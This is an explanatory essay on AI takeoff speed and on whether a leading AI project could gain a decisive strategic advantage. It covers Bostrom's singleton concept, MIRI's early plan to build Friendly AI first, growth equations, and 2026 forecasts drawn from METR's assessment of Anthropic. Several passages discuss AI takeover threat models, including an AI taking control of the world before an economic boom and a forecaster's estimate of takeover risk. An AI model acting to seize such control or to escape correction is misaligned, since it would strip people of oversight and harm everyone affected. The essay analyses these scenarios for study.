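# Takeoff speed and whether the leading AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage

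## Takeoff, world control and the plan to build Friendly AI first

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. Governments, rival companies and the public would have time to respond to a takeoff that lasted decades, but if it lasted a weekend, the owner of the system might be the only party able to influence the outcome. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the fast scenario to a wide audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that it could leave a single AI project in control of the world. More than a decade earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had concluded from a similar view of takeoff that a careful team should build the first superintelligence and make sure beforehand that its goals are right.

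### Takeoff and its speeds

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by the clock. He asks how long it will take to get from the first human-level general machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent one, and Katja Grace lists his three answers in *Superintelligence 6*, one of the guides she wrote for an online reading group on the book in 2014:

- a fast takeoff takes minutes to days;
- a moderate takeoff takes months or years;
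- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.

The classes leave gaps (a takeoff of three weeks is neither fast nor moderate), but the exact borders matter little. Speed matters because it determines how much people can do during the takeoff. Two days is too short to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, so in a fast takeoff only the preparations people have already made will count. A moderate takeoff gives people time to react in some ways, such as stealing the leader's work, and a slow one gives them time to build new institutions. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not rule out a slow one. He bases this on a simple equation for the growth of intelligence, an argument Grace calls one of the most controversial in the book.

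The length of a takeoff also depends on the chosen endpoint. On Bostrom's illustrative curve, a single system first passes human level, then matches the combined capability of human civilisation, and finally reaches what he calls strong superintelligence. Someone who measures to the level of civilisation will report a shorter takeoff than someone who measures to strong superintelligence, even if they agree about everything else.

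Another widely used definition is based on economic growth rather than machine intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists Bostrom's classes alongside a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval. A five-year takeoff could be slow by this test but would still be moderate by Bostrom's. Two people can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" while expecting the same events in the same years. Bostrom's argument about world control depends on how long takeoff lasts in calendar time.

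### Decisive strategic advantage, singleton, multipolar outcome

The winner of a fast takeoff might hold what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. That is a very high bar. A country with a large nuclear arsenal can wreck the world without being able to rule it, and a ruler would also have to be safe from other people's weapons. The superiority required also changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might be quite inadequate today.

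The atomic bomb is the usual test case for a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one reader suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage in the first year after it built the bomb, if it had been willing to destroy Soviet cities and keep producing weapons before the Soviet Union could recover. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, any small group within the bomb project would have found it hard to do the same. If the United States did have a decisive advantage, it did not try to use it.

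Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within its reach.

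A singleton can take many forms. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. He also allows for a singleton with no government, in which every sufficiently advanced culture shares the same basic values, or in which a moral code has spread everywhere because those who follow it favour one another. A singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable day to day.

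A singleton may also be good, bad or neutral. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and could stop a scramble for space that burns up the resources the contestants are fighting over. It could also prevent one state or clique from using a new technology to seize most of the world's wealth. The risk is that the singleton is a bad one. When a single state ruins itself today, other states overtake it or intervene, some of its people leave, and better-run neighbours give reformers something to copy. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to limit the damage in these ways. In Bostrom's phrase, "All the eggs are in one basket." In 2005 he thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

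In a *multipolar outcome*, the opposite of a singleton, several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Today's world is multipolar in the ordinary political sense. Neither outcome has to come about through a race. States could set up a singleton by treaty without any of them holding a decisive strategic advantage, and the holder of such an advantage could decline to use it, leaving many centres of power.

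### Who wanted to build it first

Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, took the fast-takeoff picture most seriously as a guide to action. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's account, the founders at first simply wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realised that such a machine would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to that problem. Its official mission from 2000 to 2006 was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which takes the wording from the institute's tax filings. The institute meant to build this AI itself, although it was also starting to promote Friendly AI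 to other AI projects, according to a notice on the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* page.

*Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits people without harming them, and continues to do so however much it improves itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how one might design it. Its default scenario was a single "seed" AI, a program built to improve itself, which becomes superintelligent and develops advanced technology about as fast as physical limits allow. The first such system to pass human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

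Part of this was deliberate overdesign. Yudkowsky observed that a conservative revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic and heavy trucks. He thought designers of Friendly AI should be conservative in the engineer's sense. They should plan for a takeoff of weeks or hours and for an AI that has its own molecular manufacturing and no need to bargain with humans. They should allow for no irrecoverable error on the way to superhuman ability, and they should not count on being able to pull the plug. He also asked them to consider a world of many AIs with different goals, which he regarded as the harder case because one unfriendly system among millions could do severe damage. Planning for the ultrarapid takeoff of a single AI provided a safety margin, but he also thought such a takeoff was the most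 likely course of events.

Yudkowsky distinguished having power from lording it over people, and argued that a Friendly AI could safely hold absolute power if it lacked the evolved human tendency to abuse it. The AI would act as a "Transition Guide", developing dangerous technologies safely and helping humanity through the transition. One possible result was a "Sysop", a superintelligence that works like an operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make it impossible to harm anyone without their consent, but otherwise leave people free. A Sysop would be an unobtrusive form of what Bostrom calls a singleton.

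The plan was for a careful project to create the first superintelligence, with the right goals, before anyone else created one with the wrong goals or without considering its goals at all. Over time, it became less definite who would build it. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, wrote in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually had in mind MIRI itself, "or at least, a functional equivalent". Muehlhauser was less sure that this was best, and noted that few people gave a non-profit research organisation much chance of being first. The two compromised on a new mission statement, in which MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals.

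Yudkowsky explained his side the same year in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a discussion with sceptical outsiders published by Open Philanthropy. He said civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and he did not expect that to change, so the mission was "just go do it". The work did not have to happen at MIRI, but the project that did it would need far more concern than was then visible in AI research. It would need that concern from the start, because he had little hope of handing a list of safety results to a team that had already built something powerful. He also argued that a team that could honestly show a 90 per cent chance that a superintelligence would behave well could probably reach 99.99999 per cent, and should. Muehlhauser described the means as a mixture of proofs about some properties of the system, statistical tests of some parts and redundant hardware. A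 *guaranteed goal system* is an AI's goals together with a proof, or evidence nearly as strong, that they are right and will survive self-modification.

People who were around at the time still disagree about how literally to take this plan. Wei Dai, who says he had argued against it since 2004, described it in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) as a plan to build a "world-altering Friendly AI". He had first written that the AI was to take over the world, but changed the wording after others objected. One commenter, who had spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a more modest plan, mainly to do technical research, build up a field and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. Another recalled a deliberate switch around 2016, from designing an AI that would pursue humanity's values at its own discretion to designing a more limited one that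 would stabilise the world and leave the larger task for later. The founding mission and the 2001 treatise leave little doubt that the institute set out to build the first superintelligence. It is less clear how far it still meant to do so itself by the mid-2010s. MIRI has since given up the plan and now calls for AI development to stop altogether until someone has solved the problem of aligning superintelligence with human values.

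### The argument in six steps

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky wrote the case for building first as a numbered proof. Put together from what both of them held, it goes like this:

1. Takeoff is fast. AI passes from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, before anyone outside can do much about it.
2. The leading project's head start therefore becomes a huge gap in capability. If takeoff lasts a week and the second project is three months behind, the leader has finished before the second project begins.
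3. The gap gives the leading project, or its AI, a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The holder uses the advantage and becomes a singleton. Bostrom described the move in 2005: an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up.
5. The goals of the first superintelligence therefore decide the future. Muehlhauser compared the situation to launching a probe towards solar systems that will soon be out of reach for ever, where nothing on Earth matters to those systems unless it affects what is in the probe.
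6. So those goals must be guaranteed correct, since nobody will be left who could correct a mistake, and getting them right once is enough, since nobody will be left who could undo the success.

The first five steps are predictions, and the sixth is advice. The sixth says that a guarantee is both necessary and sufficient, but someone could accept one of these claims and reject the other. The build-first plan also requires the careful project to finish before the careless ones, which none of the steps establishes. All six could hold even if the team that finished first had never heard of Friendly AI.

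Each step can fail even if the others hold. Takeoff might be fast, but the leader might still gain little if rivals steal its model in the first hour or are only a day behind. A project might pull far ahead in research without gaining power over armies and power stations. A government might get a decisive advantage and, like the United States in 1945, not use it to take over. An elected singleton might form whose members keep changing its goals, so that the first system's values determine little. Even if the first system's goals determine everything, a near-proof might not be the right thing to demand, for instance if a machine with roughly good goals would accept correction.

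Because the steps come in sequence, their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the five predictions an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole sequence about 33 per cent. That is only the chance of this particular path. A single project might also come to control the world after a takeoff that lasts years, if it holds its lead or keeps its rivals from getting the chips they need.

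## What makes a takeoff fast or slow

Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate takeoff rests on an equation in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that people and machines put into making an AI system smarter. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace calls the equation relating them true by definition, since any rate of progress will fit it given the right value for recalcitrance. To make a prediction with it, one has to say how the two quantities will change once AI reaches human level.

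Bostrom thinks optimization power will increase, because a system with human-level abilities will attract money and researchers, and will do more of the research itself as it improves. Eventually it will reach *crossover*, the point after which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. From then on, each gain in ability also adds to the effort behind the next one.

Grace uses Google to show how far most technology is from crossover. Suppose the company made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and Google makes its next improvement about 0.05 per cent faster. For Google to reach crossover, its products would have to do much of the work that its employees now do.

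Bostrom also thinks recalcitrance will probably fall. Programmers might lack only one key insight, and finding it would produce a sudden leap. An AI that could read might quickly absorb much of what humanity has written, or its owners might make it far more capable just by buying more computers. Human organisations, by contrast, have high recalcitrance. A vast number of people work on running them better, yet the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year.

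Grace found this part of the case weak. She argued that a project able to build human-level AI would probably have already trained it on the internet and bought plenty of hardware, so those gains would come too early to drive a takeoff. She was largely right about the internet, since language models were trained on much of its public content years before they were useful as researchers. She also doubted that attention and money speed up progress as much as Bostrom expects. Governments sharply increased their funding for renewable energy in the early 1980s, but the measures of technical progress she looked at hardly changed. Her main doubt was whether a project would reach crossover at all, because effort on many technologies rises without any one project contributing about as much to its own improvement as the rest of the world does.

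### Exponential growth and runaway growth

If *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimization power and *R* is recalcitrance, then dI/dt = O/R. Long before crossover, *O* comes from human researchers and hardly depends on *I*. If they work at a steady pace and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. Well past crossover, nearly all of *O* comes from the AI, so *O* is roughly proportional to *I*, and with suitable units O = I.

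If recalcitrance is a constant R, this gives dI/dt = I/R, which has the solution I(t) = I₀e^(t/R), where I₀ is the starting level. Growth is then exponential, with a fixed doubling time of about 0.69R, but it can still be slow. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if intelligence doubles once a year and ten days if it doubles once a day.

If recalcitrance falls as ability rises, so that R = k/I for some constant k, the equation becomes dI/dt = I²/k. Its solution is I(t) = I₀/(1 − t/T), where T = k/I₀, and intelligence goes to infinity as t approaches T. The first doubling takes half of T, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. No machine can become infinitely intelligent, so in practice growth would keep speeding up until something missing from the equation, such as the supply of chips, limited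 it.

Growth can run away even if recalcitrance falls less steeply than that. If R = k/I^a, each doubling takes 2^(−a) times as long as the one before, so for any a above zero, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year, that time is two years when a is 1 and about fifteen when a is 0.1. If a is negative, recalcitrance rises with ability and each doubling takes longer than the last. Takeoff could then take decades even with the AI doing all of its own research.

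### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

The best-known critic of Yudkowsky's case for runaway growth was the economist Robin Hanson. Their main exchange took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky defended the scenario he had planned for in 2001, in which each AI builds a better one and takeoff lasts weeks or hours. Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he pictured many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology giving inventors a starting point for others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways.

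Hanson asked why the explosion argument did not apply to other tools that help people make better tools. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had proposed using computers to build a toolset that would rapidly improve itself, and no explosion followed. Yudkowsky replied in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", which MIRI later included in its collected edition of their debate. In Bostrom's terms, Engelbart's tools never came near crossover, because people still did nearly all the thinking. That explains why past tools did not cause an explosion, but it does not show that an AI project would reach crossover quickly. When Hanson reviewed *Superintelligence*, he was still unconvinced that a single project could soon match the capacity of the whole world.

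In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) shifted the argument to the period before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI. He reasoned that somebody would build a slightly worse AI first, because it would be easier to make. That AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the more intelligent AI would bring. He expected AI that could raise world growth to 50 per cent a year to come years before AI that could raise it to 100 per cent. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

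Yudkowsky agrees that a weaker version of a technology usually comes first, but doubts that it makes much difference. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but nobody had time to do anything useful with it in that state.

Economic output may also be a poor measure of takeoff speed. If an AI took control of the world before the economy boomed, no four-year doubling would happen, and Christiano's test would count the takeoff as fast even if the research had been gradual. A takeoff that passes the test as slow could also still feel sudden. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI can replace human labour perfectly and AI output triples every year. Four years before AI output catches up with human output, it is about 1 per cent as large. Leaving aside ordinary growth in human output, total output then grows by about 2,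 7, 20 and 50 per cent in successive years, and by 100 per cent in the year after that. With a little ordinary growth, output doubles over the first four years, so this takeoff just qualifies as slow. Most people would probably notice nothing unusual until about two years before it was over.

### Continuity and duration

People in this dispute often confuse whether progress is continuous with how long it takes. The runaway curve has no jumps, but a system following it can go from human level to the limits of physics in a week. A discontinuous takeoff could also be slow. A single insight might produce human-level AI overnight, and further progress might then take decades of work.

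Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a path in which AI improves steadily, and disruptively, until its general intelligence is slightly below human level, then crosses some threshold and suddenly improves much faster. It quotes the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, who similarly thought any fast takeoff would probably begin in a world already well into a slow one. On this reading, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano thought the disagreement was mostly about the period before powerful AI.

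The evidence so far favours continuity, in the sense that powerful but incomplete AI came first. In November 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said that OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but could not do his video editor's job. Continuity so far does not settle how long the remaining progress will take. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This period starts earlier than the one Bostrom uses. Bostrom's argument needs a short takeoff, but continuity also matters to it, because rivals are more likely to have nearly equal systems if progress is continuous.

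### Computing power, experiments and data

An AI that did all the thinking in AI research would still need chips to train new models and test ideas. Chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff lasting weeks or months would have to come mainly from better software running on existing chips. Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, wrote about this software-only acceleration with Daniel Eth in 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Whether software alone could drive a fast takeoff depends mainly on whether this loop is strong enough to speed up while the stock of chips stays fixed.

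In a simple model, each doubling of cumulative research effort yields r doublings in software quality, and research labour doubles whenever software quality does. The threshold between accelerating and slowing progress is r = 1, where every doubling of software quality takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, so the growth rate keeps rising. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the growth rate keeps falling.

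Limited computing power makes the threshold harder to reach. If labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of their product, doubling the labour with a fixed stock of chips raises effort by only 41 per cent. Growth then keeps accelerating only if r is above 2. If experiments depend even more tightly on computing power, the speed-up is capped, however many AI researchers are at work.

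Slow experiments could be another bottleneck. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence helps a researcher choose which hypothesis to test but does not shorten the test. In Luuk's model, a researcher finds the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool where a fraction p are good, so the chance of picking a good idea is β + (1 − β)p. A more intelligent researcher, with a higher β, has the largest advantage over a less intelligent one when good ideas are rare, but that advantage cannot exceed the ratio of their β values. A perfect researcher (β = 1) therefore makes discoveries at most ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1. The length of each test matters at least as much. In Luuk's simulations, the perfect researcher needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital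 field and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

That ceiling holds only if researchers test one idea at a time and never find a quicker test. AI companies can run many small experiments at once. Luuk also accepts that trial and error is much faster in purely digital fields, and most AI research is digital. Slow experiments should therefore delay new drugs or manufacturing methods more than they delay the AI's own improvement. The main exception is training the largest models, which takes a long time.

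Other sceptics, such as Cindy Wu, argue that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague aims into targets that a model cannot game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that AI research already has plenty of clear targets, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped to fund, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and that most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and machine-written text. Machine learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so an AI good at machine learning could presumably do it too. This answers the objection only partly, at best, for skills such as long-range planning,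 where a result may take years to judge.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best public measurement of this feedback loop. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the work between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, though METR did not test those models itself. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

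METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published numbers are based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
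| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Under different assumptions about difficulty, the estimated speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published scores alone therefore cannot rule out a speed-up of only 10 per cent. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later change. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump.

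METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. New training methods can speed up progress without any AI doing research. For instance, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

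Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a plausible reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement for both the headline figure and the share due to AI. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

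By a crude calculation, these figures put Anthropic a little short of crossover. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 unit to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 of the 2 units, or 40 per cent of the current pace. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life".

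Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, counts labour instead and argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons that better algorithms and more training compute both raise capabilities, so if only the algorithms sped up, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the boost to labour is four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

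A tenfold boost would mean that AI was already supplying most of the effective labour. Anthropic employees gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on her assumption about how much experiments matter.

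Davidson found the results much more informative about some stages of the loop than others. More capable models seem to supply much more research labour than he had thought. The results also count against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. But they do not test the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that limited computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms might work only at a larger scale of training, in which case a fixed stock of chips would slow progress more than small experiments suggest. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson thinks the evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration "could still go either way".

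### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's findings led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. The most detailed revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November 2026. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

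Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI will become a superhuman researcher. A straight-line projection of AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in employees' own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the methods draw on recent data from the same company and the full model had just failed to predict that data. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote the update in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

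Christiano also sees a rapid takeoff as a serious possibility. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published that month, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same period closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. His main short-term worry, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that AI development is becoming automated, which could rapidly increase the quantity and quality of research labour.

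This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because in 2018 Christiano was mostly arguing about what would come before powerful AI. Still, it fits badly with his own test, because world output has not been growing fast enough to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within a year soon afterwards, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would count as fast. It could count as slow only if the economy took several years to respond.

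Others expect a slower pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. In a published discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

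Most of these are forecasts of when AI will reach some level, but Bostrom's classes depend on how long takeoff lasts. If a superhuman researcher arrived in mid-2027 and AI beat experts at almost everything by the end of that year, the gap would be months. Davidson's simple model, which Lifland and colleagues also consulted, gives about a year to superintelligence if software improvements alone can keep AI progress accelerating. Both figures fit Bostrom's moderate class.

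A fast takeoff would require research to speed up much more than anyone has measured. Suppose that getting from human level to superintelligence would take ten years at today's pace of research. It would take five years at twice that pace and one year at ten times that pace. Getting there in a week would require research to run about 500 times as fast, which would be impossible if computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. If the distance is much greater than ten years of progress at today's pace, and research only doubles in speed, takeoff could last decades and be slow in Bostrom's sense.

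Without such a cap, a moderate takeoff could still end very fast. If growth on the runaway curve from Bostrom's equation becomes infinite a year after the start, ability takes six months to double for the first time. Going from ten to a hundred times the starting level takes 33 days, and going from a hundred to a thousand times takes a little over three days.

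## How a head start in time becomes a gap in capability

A project is most likely to get far ahead if its takeoff ends before any rival's begins. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore compares how long takeoff lasts with the *lag*, the calendar time by which the second project trails the leading one. In a fast takeoff, which in this chapter can last up to a few weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had started. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, and none would ever be far enough ahead to dominate the rest. In a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

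To gauge realistic lags, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months (very approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
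| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The lag for the fusion bomb is longer than the dates suggest, apparently because it is measured to the first Soviet two-stage bomb, in November 1955, rather than to the cruder 1953 device.

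All six lags are longer than a takeoff of days and shorter than one of decades. Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. The sample is small, though, and both superpowers spent heavily on all six. Weaker states took much longer. Britain tested its first fission bomb seven years after the United States, and China nineteen years after. Three of the six lags were four months or less, so a takeoff lasting half a year could easily have included both rivals.

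Lags have also shrunk over the centuries. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, but no country could keep a modern technology to itself for that long. Bostrom thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten lags further, but not to zero. Some projects will have better staff or luckier ideas, and a rival that backed the wrong approach may need months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. In the discussion under Katja Grace's guide to the chapter, one reader asked why a rival with access to the leader's code would not run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers.

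### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two projects follow the same exponential curve, on which capability doubles every T months, and the second project starts L months after the first. After t months, the leader has multiplied its starting capability by 2^(t/T) and the follower by 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives the leader's advantage:

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/T)

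The leading project's advantage depends only on how many times capability doubles during the lag, and it stays the same as long as both projects are growing.

| Doubling time | One-week lag | One-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.05 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 64 |
| 1 week | 2 | 20 | 67 million |

If capability doubled every week, a six-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 2^26, or 67 million, but a real takeoff may not have room for that much growth. If a takeoff multiplies capability by 1,000 over D months, a lead of L months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1,000^(L/D), up to a maximum of 1,000 when the takeoff is no longer than the lead. With a six-month lead, the factor is about 1.2 for a takeoff of twenty years, 2 for five years, 32 for one year and 1,000 for six months or less. Bostrom classes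 both one-year and five-year takeoffs as moderate, so it makes sense that he leaves open whether a moderate takeoff would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

These factors are easiest to interpret as amounts of work. A project that is ahead by a factor of 1.4 has the equivalent of fourteen researchers to its rival's ten, which is a useful but not overwhelming lead. There is no agreed unit for intelligence itself, and Bostrom calls his growth equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

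Under runaway growth, even a short lag can become a large gap in capability. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the leader's capability is proportional to 1/(F − t), where F is the time at which it would become infinite. The follower is L months behind on the same curve, so its capability is proportional to 1/(F + L − t). The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is therefore 1 + L/(F − t), which keeps growing as F approaches. With a six-month lag, the leader is twice as capable as the follower six months before F, 11 times as capable 18 days before, and about 100 times as capable just under two days before.

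If F is measured from the start of the leader's takeoff and the follower lags by L, then at time F the leader's capability is infinite in the model and the follower's is F/L times its starting level. If the takeoff lasts a year, a follower six months behind has only doubled its capability by then, while a follower one week behind has reached 52 times its starting level. In practice, physical limits would stop the leader at some finite level, and the follower would reach the same level after a further delay of L if nobody prevented it, so the leader would have only about that long to use its advantage, however large the gap.

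Bostrom makes a similar point with an example. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to crossover, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. One project starts six months before the next. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, and the follower does not reach crossover until month 15. Bostrom compares the projects to cyclists climbing a hill, where the distance between them grows suddenly when the first one passes the top and starts down the other side.

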